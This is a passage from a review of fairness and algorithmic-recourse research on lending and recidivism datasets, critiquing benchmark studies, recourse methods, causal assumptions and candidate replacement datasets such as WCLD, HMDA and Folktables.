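The same study holds FICO's external risk estimate fixed. Carol can't edit that number, but it summarises the same credit record as the other columns, so it would probably improve if she paid down her cards. Holding it fixed leaves out part of the benefit of paying them down and can make it seem that a person has no way to get approved.

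German Credit mixes traits of the borrower with terms of the loan. A rejected borrower's easiest option is often to ask for less money, but *Feature Responsiveness Scores* fixes the amount, duration and purpose, leaving only 9 of its 36 features open to change. Letting the amount vary freely would cause other problems, because a smaller loan over the same period means a smaller instalment, which is recorded in a separate column.

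The study's rules let people open checking accounts but not close them, which is probably the wrong way round. Its data have separate columns for "male" and "single", which could only have come from the old, incorrect code table. If the checking account categories come from that table too, "no account" actually marks the borrowers with the healthiest accounts, and the rules prevent anyone else from moving into this safest category.

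The monthly columns in Default Credit record past months, so Mei, the client with status code 2 for August and September, can't go back and pay her August bill. If she pays every bill in full from October on, both codes will be gone once the six-month window covers October to March. By then all 18 monthly columns will have changed, but a program that edits only her August status code will report a sparsity of 1.

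### What the benchmarks of recourse methods found

Pawelczyk and colleagues built the software library CARLA and used it to compare 11 recourse methods on Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, a lending dataset from a 2011 contest. They also counted how often each method changed a feature it was supposed to keep fixed. Some of their results for logistic regression on COMPAS are below.

| Method | How it searches | Validity | Fixed features changed per person |
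|---|---|---|---|
| AR (Ustun and colleagues) | Integer programming | 0% | – |
| Growing Spheres | Random points at increasing distances | 100% | 0.02 |
| Wachter | Small steps that raise the prediction | 100% | 0.79 |
| DiCE | The same, with a reward for diverse options | 100% | 0.90 |
| REVISE | Through a model of which rows are realistic | 100% | 1.03 |
| FACE-KNN | Along a chain of real people | 100% | 1.57 |
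| CEM-VAE | Small steps, with a penalty for unrealistic rows | 100% | 2.14 |

Most of the methods with perfect validity achieved it partly by changing a defendant's race, sex or age. The main text lists only race and sex as fixed, but an average of 2.14 violations is impossible with two features, so age must have counted too. Methods that aim for realistic rows, which can still describe a different person, violated these constraints more often than Growing Spheres did.

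Growing Spheres found a permitted change for at least 98% of these defendants with the same features fixed, so AR's 0% does not mean that no such change existed. AR more likely failed because of how CARLA set it up, or because of extra limits on its search.

CARLA also uses an unusual label. According to the appendix, its models predict whether COMPAS gave someone a high score, rather than whether that person was arrested again. That would explain why they are 84% to 85% accurate, while good models of rearrest reach about 68%.

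CARLA's comparison depends on its versions of the methods behaving like the originals. Ahmed and colleagues checked this for 27 methods in June 2026. They could compare their own results with published numbers for 15 of the methods, and counted results within 15% of each other as a match.

| Method | Published numbers matched |
|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 |
| APAS | 57 of 58 |
| ProPlace | 18 of 20 |
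| ROAR | 36 of 72 |
| Diverse Dist. | 57 of 132 |
| Growing Spheres | 1 of 4 |
| All 15 methods | 517 of 725 (71%) |

The researchers label 18 methods, including Growing Spheres, "reproducible", which means only that the original code and data are available. For the other 12 methods, they either had no published numbers to check against or could not repeat the original experiment. They tested Wachter's method on a small invented problem, and for DiCE they confirmed only that its suggestions were more diverse than those of simpler variants. They marked every claim they could test as fully verified for only three methods (CFVAE, APAS and ProPlace).

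The methods' results depended heavily on the type of model. On COMPAS, switching from a linear model to a neural network reduced CFVAE's validity from 100% to 38% and that of another method, LARR, from 100% to 0%. Smaller differences mean little because each test used at most 50 people. Even with 50, a validity of 88% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

Their summary tables lack CARLA's column for broken rules, which would have been useful. On Adult, sex and age are supposed to stay fixed, but with a linear model several methods changed all 51 encoded columns on average. Unless those columns exclude sex and age, the methods changed both, even if only slightly.

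It is also uncertain which dataset they call "Credit". They cite Give Me Some Credit, which has no column for sex, but describe a column called "isMale". They may have used Default Credit, on which good models also reach an AUC of about 0.77.

A rejected applicant also needs the advice to stay valid until she reapplies, by which time the lender may have a new model. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by finding changes with a model trained on German Credit and checking them on one trained on South German Credit, which contains the same 1,000 loans with corrected codes. They treat the second dataset as data from the future, but no time passed between the two, so the test only measures whether the changes remain valid after retraining on corrected data. With neural networks, the share that did ranged from 34% to 100%.

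### People with no permitted change

Suppose a model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. A 65-year-old can save more but can't get younger, so no permitted change will get her approved. When a recourse method returns nothing for an applicant, there may be no such change, as in her case, or the method may have failed to find one.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* adapts a procedure by Kothari and colleagues to tell these cases apart. The procedure lists every combination of feature values a person could reach under the rules. If the model rejects all of them, the person has no recourse. This works only for features with a limited number of values, so the study first turns most columns into yes-or-no questions, such as whether card debt is at least 50% of the limits.

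| Rejected applicants | HELOC, logistic regression | HELOC, boosted trees | German Credit, logistic regression | German Credit, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 22% | 53% | 7% | 12% |
| Can succeed by changing one feature | 41% | 25% | 74% | 68% |
| Must change several features | 37% | 22% | 18% | 20% |

On HELOC the two models predict almost equally well, with test AUCs of 0.788 and 0.785, but about 730 people have no recourse under logistic regression and about 1,770 have none under boosted trees. A lender who compared only the models' AUCs would miss this difference.

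The exact percentages are less reliable. The HELOC figures cover only 5,842 people, because the study dropped 44% of the rows for missing data. The shares of people without recourse may also be too high, because the study treats the risk estimate in HELOC and the loan amount in German Credit as fixed, and letting either change could give some of these people a way to be approved. The shares would be minimum estimates if every constraint were indisputable, as the study claims, but these two are not.

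The study then tested whether the explanations lenders send would help applicants. American lenders commonly list up to four main reasons for a refusal, often chosen with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of permitted changes to it that would get the person approved. In an invented example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so the guarantor feature scores 1, and her age scores 0.

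For logistic regression on HELOC, 77% of SHAP explanations and 93% of LIME explanations listed no feature that a rejected applicant could change on its own to get approved. These figures include the 59% of rejected applicants who had no such feature. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed at least one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

On German Credit, SHAP never listed a useful feature under logistic regression, although 74% of rejected borrowers had one. This is partly because the study's rules don't let borrowers ask for a smaller loan, so a letter telling a borrower that her loan was too large counts as useless.

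Explanations that use responsiveness scores list only useful features, by construction, and people who can't succeed with a single change get no list. The study suggests withholding explanations from people without recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead. Alerting them is sensible, but withholding explanations has a drawback. The study points out that the notices also help people spot errors in their records and signs of discrimination, and people without recourse may need this help most.

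### Whether equal predictions give equal recourse

Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people in each of two groups. The rejected people in group A all have a predicted probability of 45%, just below the cutoff, and those in group B have 20%. The selection rates are equal, but the rejected people in group B have to change much more to be approved. This example is enough to prove that equal selection rates don't guarantee equal recourse. Experiments on real data can measure how large the differences in recourse are and test whether common fairness methods increase them.

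Cavus and Yardimci studied this in November 2026 on German Credit, Default Credit, HELOC, Give Me Some Credit and Adult. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on 75% of each dataset, then took up to 50 rejected people per group from the rest. They generated recourse in three ways:

- What-If finds the most similar real person whom the model approves and uses that person's features.
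- NICE also starts from a similar approved person but copies over one feature at a time, to keep the number of changes small.
- MOC evolves a population of candidate changes, balancing distance, number of changes, predicted probability and plausibility. The researchers kept the candidate closest to the original person.

For each score they calculated

burden = max(0, average for the unprivileged group − average for the privileged group)

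They applied it to the distance, the number of features changed, and how far the new prediction lies above the cutoff. The last does not measure effort. Someone approved by a wide margin may even be better off, since a small change to the model would not reverse the decision.

The three kinds of model did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they are equally fair, because there were only five datasets and the result for distance was close to significant (p = 0.058). The recourse methods differed significantly in distance (p = 0.014) and margin (p = 0.004). MOC had almost no burden in distance or number of changes, and What-If had the most. Cavus and Yardimci conclude that MOC is the most equitable.

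At least part of this has a simpler explanation. MOC looks for small changes, and differences between small numbers tend to be small. The formula adds to the effect by replacing negative gaps with zero, so random errors don't cancel out. If two groups of 50 have the same true average cost, the expected burden is still about 8% of the standard deviation of costs between people. For the groups of 14 and 22 rejected people in German Credit, it is about 14%. A method whose costs vary widely will therefore look unfair even when it isn't. Dividing one group's average cost by the other's would have been a better comparison.

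The researchers also tried three fairness methods that alter the training data. Reweighting gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome, uniform resampling evens out the groups by copying rows, and preferential resampling copies or deletes rows near the decision boundary. On HELOC, reweighting lowered the ratio of true positive rates in logistic regression from 1.33 to 1.00. But averaged over the datasets, the burden in distance rose from 0.0076 without correction to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. The fairness methods differed significantly on this measure (p = 0.002).

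This is the study's best evidence that correcting predictions can make recourse less equal, though the effect is small. The distance is an average over all features, so in a dataset with 23 features, an increase of 0.0045 amounts to about a tenth of one feature's full range.

Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling because it had a lower burden in margin (0.09, compared with 0.20 without correction) and in number of changes. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.58 and 0.71). The method also did not clearly make predictions fairer. On the Adult dataset, it brought selection rates close together but pushed the ratio of true positive rates from about 0.92 to between 1.6 and 1.8, outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers consider acceptable.

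Of the three lending datasets covered here, only Default Credit has groups that separate women from men, which limits what anyone can conclude about people. The German Credit groups mix the sexes, and the HELOC groups differ in length of credit history. Even in Default Credit, the recommended changes may lead clients towards default, because the researchers seem to have reversed the outcome.

The paper spells out only one actionability constraint, that the protected attribute must stay fixed. If there are no others, a recourse method could propose that a client in Default Credit become younger or change her past April bill, and the effort of doing so would count towards her group's average effort.

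### No record of anyone who acted on advice

Better constraints would stop recourse methods from recommending impossible changes, but none of the four datasets has follow-up data on people who tried to carry out a recommendation. HELOC has Carol's credit report from when she applied and a label for her repayment over the next two years, but no second report from after she paid down her cards.

Researchers therefore have to assume how much effort a change takes. Paying off $1,500 might take Carol one month or two years, depending on her income, which HELOC doesn't record, but the distance is 0.15 in both cases. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distances are only "proxies for true actionability" and that judging whether advice is practical often requires asking people.

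Researchers also have to assume that the recommended change lowers a person's actual risk. In an invented example, 60% of applicants with high card debt later fall 90 days behind on payments, compared with 40% of those with low card debt. Carol borrows $1,500 from her brother to pay down her cards, and the model's estimate of her risk drops from 60% to 40%. If card debt itself causes late payments, she might really be safer. But she owes as much as before, and if people with low card debt pay on time mainly because they earn more, her risk is still 60%. The recourse is valid in both cases because validity depends only on the model's prediction, but in the second case the lender makes a bad loan and Carol may lose her house.

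### What causal methods assume instead

Causal methods try to predict what else happens when a person changes one feature. In their May 2026 paper, Plečko and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves anyone whose income exceeds her spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If the two are independent, she needs to earn 0.5 more. But suppose people spend a share α of any extra income. An increase of δ then widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs

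δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

With α = 0.6, that is 1.25, two and a half times the simple answer. If α is 1 or more, earning more will never get her approved.

Plečko and colleagues prove that ordinary data can't always determine α for a particular applicant. Suppose a feature W normally varies around 0, but varies around 1 for people who take a certain action. The model approves anyone with W of at least 1. A rejected applicant has W = 0.5, half a unit above average. If she would be above average by the same amount after acting, W would rise to 1.5 and she would be approved. If people who are above average without the action are below average by the same amount with it, W would stay at 0.5 and she would be rejected again. Both cases produce the same data, even in a randomised experiment, because nobody is observed both with and without the action.

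Earlier causal methods also assumed that everything else about a person stays the same. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to resitting an exam, where a student's ability carries over but her sleep and stress do not. Their method replaces the missing second observation with these assumptions:

- The researcher has drawn the correct diagram of which features affect which others.
- No unrecorded factor affects two features at once.
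- Changeable circumstances, such as sleep in the exam example, follow the same distribution after the person acts as before. This fails if people do better on a second attempt simply because they have practised.
- A number τ describes how closely a person's rank among similar people before the change matches her rank afterwards. At τ = 1 she keeps her place, and at τ = 0 her old rank says nothing about her new one.

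Data with one record per person contain no information about τ. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with several values of τ to see how much the answer changes. This is more honest than assuming τ = 1 without saying so. But if Carol's chance of approval is 30% at one plausible value and 80% at another, she still doesn't know whether to pay.

The assumption about unrecorded factors is hard to accept for HELOC, one of the datasets used in the paper's experiments. HELOC doesn't record income, which probably affects both card debt and late payments. A researcher could therefore mistake the benefits of a high income for the benefits of paying down a card.

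Plečko and colleagues also say what data would be needed: records of the same people before and after they act, which they call recourse data. With these records, researchers could estimate τ, test whether the paper's formula for the ranks fits, and drop the assumption of stable circumstances. HELOC can't provide them because each row is a single application.

One problem would remain even with second records, because only rejected people have a reason to act and only some of them will. The method can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features. Carol's decision would also depend on whether she can find $1,500, which her credit report doesn't show.

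## Which other datasets could replace them

Recourse researchers would gain little by switching datasets, because none of the alternatives below records what happened to people who acted on advice. Fairness researchers would gain more, since court and parole records from two other states avoid several faults of COMPAS. The lending datasets are harder to replace, because public loan data rarely include both the borrower's race and whether the borrower repaid.

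| Dataset | Size | Years | Label | Protected attributes | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCLD (Wisconsin courts) | 1,476,967 cases | 2000–2018 | New crime within two years of judgment | Race, sex, age | People convicted in the state's circuit courts |
| Georgia parole data | About 26,000 people | Released 2013–2015 | New arrest within one, two or three years | Race, sex, age | People a parole board chose to release |
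| HMDA (US mortgages) | Millions of applications a year | Ongoing | The lender's decision | Race, ethnicity, sex | Mortgage applicants, including rejected ones |
| Lending Club | 2,260,701 loans, of which 1,348,099 have a final outcome | 2007–2018 | Paid off or written off | None | Approved borrowers |
| Bank Account Fraud | Six versions of 1,000,000 applications | Eight months | Fraudulent application | Age, income, employment status | Artificial applicants modelled on real ones |

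### Court records from Wisconsin

Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) built *WCLD*, the largest of the criminal justice alternatives. They paid $12,500 for a year of electronic access to Wisconsin's public court records, downloaded about 11 million of them and kept nearly 1.5 million criminal cases.

WCLD's most obvious improvement over COMPAS is its size. It has 63,862 cases with Native American defendants and 13,540 with Asian defendants, while the usual COMPAS sample has 11 and 31 people from these groups. Even WCLD's smallest group is many times larger than researchers need to estimate an error rate with reasonable precision. The follow-up is also better, because the records ran to 2020 and Ash and colleagues left out cases that ended after 2018, which avoids the cutoff error in ProPublica's file. They removed names and dates of birth and added codes for judges and counties so that researchers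 can see whether results differ between courtrooms.

Time in custody remains a problem, because the records don't show how long anyone served. Ash and colleagues treat the label as missing when the sentence exceeds 180 days. As a result, 12.9% of black defendants' cases have no label, compared with 6.7% of white defendants' cases. It is unclear from the paper whether someone with a long sentence who committed a new crime keeps the label. If so, WCLD has the same flaw as ProPublica's data on a smaller scale, since it would include such people only when they reoffend. A second version of the label raises the limit to two years and adds the length of the sentence to the follow-up period. The two versions have nearly the same base rate (42.2% and 41.7%), so the choice probably matters little overall.

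WCLD can't replace COMPAS for studying pretrial release, because it leaves out dismissed cases and starts its follow-up period at the judgment. It also has no commercial risk scores to audit, and it omits new crimes committed in other states. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that reliable data show only who gets arrested, not who commits crimes.

Each row in the data is a case, so one defendant can fill several rows, and a random split can put the same person in both the training and test data. Researchers can avoid this by using the file's defendant codes to split by person. The label for violent reoffending also needs checking. Ash and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and non-violent, but it sometimes gave different answers for the same description, and they had no correct answers to measure its accuracy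 against.

### Parolees in Georgia

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Justice Department, published the Georgia data for a forecasting contest. NIJ says the data cover roughly 26,000 people whom Georgia released on discretionary parole between 2013 and 2015. The contest counted an arrest for a new crime as recidivism, according to NIJ's *Putting the results into context*.

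The NIJ Recidivism Challenge dataset has information that ProPublica's COMPAS file lacks, such as education, drug violations and supervision risk scores. It also comes with the contest's train/test split. *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, a notice to statisticians, recommends using this split to compare algorithms across studies and says researchers have made little use of the data so far. But methods can become tuned to a fixed split, as with the older files.

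The data still have selective labels, because a parole board chose whom to release and nobody knows how the prisoners it turned down would have behaved. The results may not apply to defendants awaiting trial, since everyone in the file had already been in prison.

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on the Georgia data. Their accuracy ranged from 65.6% for logistic regression to 73.7% for boosted trees. The paper gives the dataset's size as 250,000, about ten times the official figure. Its significance tests also greatly understate the uncertainty. For random forests, it reports a 6.4-point gap in selection rates with a test statistic of 112, which implies a standard error of 0.06 points. With 26,000 people, the standard error should be about half a point. The gap would still be statistically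 significant, at around ten standard errors from zero.

### Whether the racial gap in COMPAS appears elsewhere

Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study in which logistic regression on COMPAS data had false positive rates of 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The table compares that result with models from the other two states. A positive number means black defendants have a higher false positive rate, or the model misses more white recidivists.

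| | COMPAS | Wisconsin | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates, logistic regression | 18 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Gap in false negative rates, logistic regression | 30 points | 0.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Gap in false positive rates, boosted trees | – | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Gap in false negative rates, boosted trees | – | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

The gap between groups mostly runs in the same direction in other datasets as it does in COMPAS, but its size differs. A fairness method that looks impressive because it cuts the COMPAS gap by ten points would have almost no gap to reduce in the Wisconsin data.

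The small gaps in the Wisconsin data don't show that Wisconsin's courts treat people more fairly than Florida's, because other differences between the datasets could explain them. The base rates for black and white defendants differ by 6 points in Wisconsin and 12 in ProPublica's file. The Wisconsin regression also flags only a quarter of defendants, and models that flag fewer people tend to have smaller gaps. The inputs differ too.

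Comparing only black and white defendants would also miss the widest gap in Wisconsin. Among those who don't reoffend, the boosted trees wrongly flag 33% of Native American defendants and 20% of Hispanic defendants.

### Why mortgage data record approvals instead of repayment

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most American mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive to the government each year. Congress wanted to know whether lenders were serving the neighbourhoods where they took deposits, and it later added applicants' race and sex so that regulators could look for discrimination. The reports contain the lender's decision but no record of later payments, because both purposes concern whom lenders approve. Lenders also file soon after the end of the year, when a 30-year mortgage has barely begun, and they often sell the loan.

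HMDA includes rejected applicants, whom German Credit and Lending Club leave out. But a model trained on it learns to reproduce lenders' decisions. If lenders reject some black applicants who would have repaid, a model that also rejects them counts as accurate. Equal error rates would only mean that the model copies lenders equally well for each group. The public version also leaves out credit scores, so a gap in approval rates is not enough to prove discrimination.

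HMDA suits studies of how lenders decide, or of methods meant to equalise selection rates, since those rates don't depend on the label. Researchers can't use it to test whether a model predicts default fairly.

American law makes it hard to build a dataset with both race and repayment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex, with an exception for mortgages. Banks therefore have repayment records for credit cards and personal loans but no record of the borrowers' race. Mortgage reports include race but don't show whether the loan was repaid. This also helps explain why the two familiar datasets with both repayment and personal traits, German Credit and Default Credit, come from Germany and Taiwan.

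Someone could link the two kinds of record, but publishing the result would expose people's finances. The Federal Reserve assembled a similar dataset for a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring, using a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003, but the public version gives only totals for each score and racial group. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out of its collection of fairness datasets because nobody can train an ordinary model on those totals.

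### Lending Club and Bank Account Fraud

Lending Club, an American company that arranged personal loans online, published records of more than two million loans. The records show whether borrowers repaid, but not their race or sex. Narla compared borrowers by income instead. A gap between income groups is weak evidence of discrimination, as is a gap between the invented groups in HELOC.

The label also needs care. To get a yes-or-no outcome, Narla kept only loans that borrowers had paid off or the company had written off. This removed 40% of the file, presumably mostly loans that were still running. Among the newest loans, it keeps borrowers who defaulted quickly or repaid early and drops those paying on schedule. This resembles the error in ProPublica's two-year file, although here the base rate could move in either direction. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only loans whose full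 term has passed.

Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, published the Bank Account Fraud data in 2022. They trained a generative model on real bank account applications and used it to create artificial applicants. The data comes in six versions of a million rows each. One imitates the original data, and the other five add known biases, such as a higher fraud rate in one group. Researchers can use them to test how a method performs as one bias changes.

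The dataset is a poor substitute for credit data because it records fraud instead of missed payments. Only about 1% of the applications are fraudulent, so a model that never predicts fraud would be about 99% accurate. The dataset does not include race or sex.

### Folktables as a model of replacement

The best example of replacing a benchmark is Adult, the census file that fairness researchers use most. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) first traced the file's source by searching more than 400 variables in a 1994 census survey for matches, then rebuilt a slightly larger version with each person's exact income.

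The original records only whether someone earned more than $50,000. In 1994, 76% of all earners, 88% of black earners and 89% of women made less than that. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting that they earned less than $50,000. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, so the model appears to favour them.

Ding and colleagues had exact incomes, so they could vary the income threshold. Fairness gaps changed considerably with the threshold, and equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than at $50,000. Many published results on Adult therefore depend on a $50,000 threshold chosen in the 1990s.

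Folktables is a software package that builds datasets from a large US census survey. It offers five tasks: predicting income, public health insurance coverage, a recent move, employment and a long commute. The income task has data on 1,664,500 people for 2018. Each task covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, so researchers can check whether a result holds in other places and at other times.

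A fairness result from one state often doesn't hold in others. One method of equalising selection rates reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A model that met the fairness target in the state it was trained on could miss it elsewhere, although the gaps were stable from year to year.

More data didn't remove unfairness either, because a larger sample makes the measurement more precise without making the groups' circumstances more alike. The gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 points in the rebuilt Adult data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which have 32 times as many people.

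Folktables also made much larger experiments possible. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) trained 11,000 models on the five Folktables tasks and a medical dataset.

Folktables doesn't cover credit or recidivism because the census survey doesn't ask whether people repaid a loan or were arrested. Responses are confidential, so outsiders can't link them to credit reports or court files. Ding and colleagues intended the tasks for studying algorithms and warn against treating the results as findings about inequality. Predictions of a person's commute aren't used to make major decisions about her, so readers are less likely to misinterpret the results than with COMPAS, but good results are also weaker evidence about any real decision.

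Researchers can copy the approach of finding the original source, publishing the code that turns it into a dataset, keeping the exact values and adding new years. In criminal justice, WCLD comes closest to this approach. Lending has no equivalent public source.

### FairGround and the choice of datasets

*Bias Begins with Data*, by Simson and colleagues, introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 existing datasets with software that prepares and splits them in a standard way. The researchers combined the datasets with different protected attributes to get 136 scenarios. They then ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five splits of each scenario, which produced 5,440 models.

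No method was consistently best, and many had little effect. Simson and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that predict how well a method will work. One property, how accurately a model can guess the protected attribute from the other columns, mattered for all seven methods. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A result on COMPAS is therefore more likely to carry over to a dataset that resembles it in these respects than to another dataset about crime.

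Three of the seven methods tested never came first on either of two fairness measures on the three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, but every method came first at least once on the full FairGround collection. A researcher who used only the popular datasets might have discarded methods that work well on other datasets.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a larger collection gives every method more chances to come first. If seven equally good methods were ranked at random, a given method would have a 63% chance of never coming first in three comparisons, but only about a 0.1% chance in 44. There must be several comparisons per dataset, since four methods came first on the three popular datasets, but the same reasoning applies. The unstable rankings are better evidence that one dataset isn't enough to determine which method is best.

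The 44 datasets also come from only 22 sources. They include four versions of German Credit, three of COMPAS and ten datasets from Folktables.

Simson and colleagues offer smaller collections of scenarios on which the methods behave as differently as possible. The 22-scenario collection includes three versions of German Credit. All three have the same 1,000 borrowers, so any differences in the methods' results across them can only come from how the data were coded, the choice of protected attribute or chance. A researcher who wants independent evidence would need to pick one version of each source.

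### One fairness method on eight evaluations

Narla's September 2026 study tests more directly whether a result on COMPAS holds on other datasets. It applied ThresholdOptimizer, the tool that sets a different cutoff for each group, in eight evaluations. Two used the same law school data, so the study has seven independent data sources. The table shows the gap in selection rates before and after the correction, in percentage points. For COMPAS and Folktables, it leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set.

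| Data and groups compared | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 38.5 → 18.7 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Folktables income, race | 30.1 → 11.4 | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Law school, race | 32.9 → 1.1 | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Student mathematics, sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
| Medical survey, race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Lending Club, income | 1.8 → 1.9 | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Farm business loans, type of business | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.9 → 3.1 |

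The tool roughly halved the gap on COMPAS and nearly eliminated it on the law school data, although both began with gaps of more than 30 points. From the COMPAS result alone, a researcher could have correctly predicted that the tool helps when the gap is large, but not how much it helps. That result would not have helped the researcher predict what the tool did on the two lending datasets.

The direction of the COMPAS result depended on eight of the 1,235 defendants in the test set, seven of them Asian and one Native American. With all six racial groups included, the gap for logistic regression rose from 54.5 to 71.4 points. Without those eight defendants, the gap fell for all three kinds of model that Narla tried.

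On the Lending Club data, the boosted trees predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers before the correction, so the gap between income groups could not be more than a few percentage points. But they flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest, although the poorest quarter's actual default rate was only 1.4 times as high. Narla calls this model "near-fair", which obscures the large relative difference.

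After the correction, the two rates were almost equal, but poorer borrowers were no better off, because the tool equalised the rates by flagging far more people at every income. It flagged about 40% of borrowers in each income group, though only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the change had nothing to do with fairness, because the tool also switched from the usual 50% cutoff to cutoffs that maximise balanced accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the study didn't separate the two effects. Testing an ordinary model with the new cutoff would have done so.

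### What simulated data can and can't test

Simulated data, which Bao and colleagues suggested as an alternative to COMPAS, contain true outcomes that these datasets lack, such as who really reoffended or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers can also generate as many records as they need, change one bias at a time and avoid exposing anyone's criminal record.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi included simulated data in their benchmark for these reasons. They used the program BiasOnDemand to generate records for 30,000 people in each of six configurations, with biases such as unequal group sizes or a feature recorded wrongly for one group. They adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias.

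That produces a demanding test, but a simulation includes only the biases its author thought of, which is the main objection to testing methods this way. The researchers made the gap large, so its size is not evidence of how much bias real data contain. An author can also unintentionally simulate exactly the problem that a new method solves. If the method assumes that police miss recidivists at random and the simulation hides them at random, the method will probably pass the test, even if real police do not miss them at random.

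In the earlier example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, whether the actual false positive rates were equal depended on which recidivists police missed. A model can therefore be fair in one simulation and unfair in another, even if both match the same arrest data exactly.

Ash and colleagues, who created partly artificial datasets from WCLD for an earlier study, argue that large real datasets make such simulations more realistic. For example, a researcher could treat WCLD's labels as correct, erase a third of the new crimes in one group, train a model on the altered labels and test it against the original ones. Only the erasures would be invented, and the links between age, prior offences and reoffending would still come from real cases.

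The researcher would still have to decide whose crimes to erase. She could erase crimes at random, erase mostly minor offences, or erase mostly crimes by people with no criminal record, whom the police may be less likely to suspect. If she ran the experiment under all three rules and reported any under which the method failed, readers could see whether the method depends on a particular rule.
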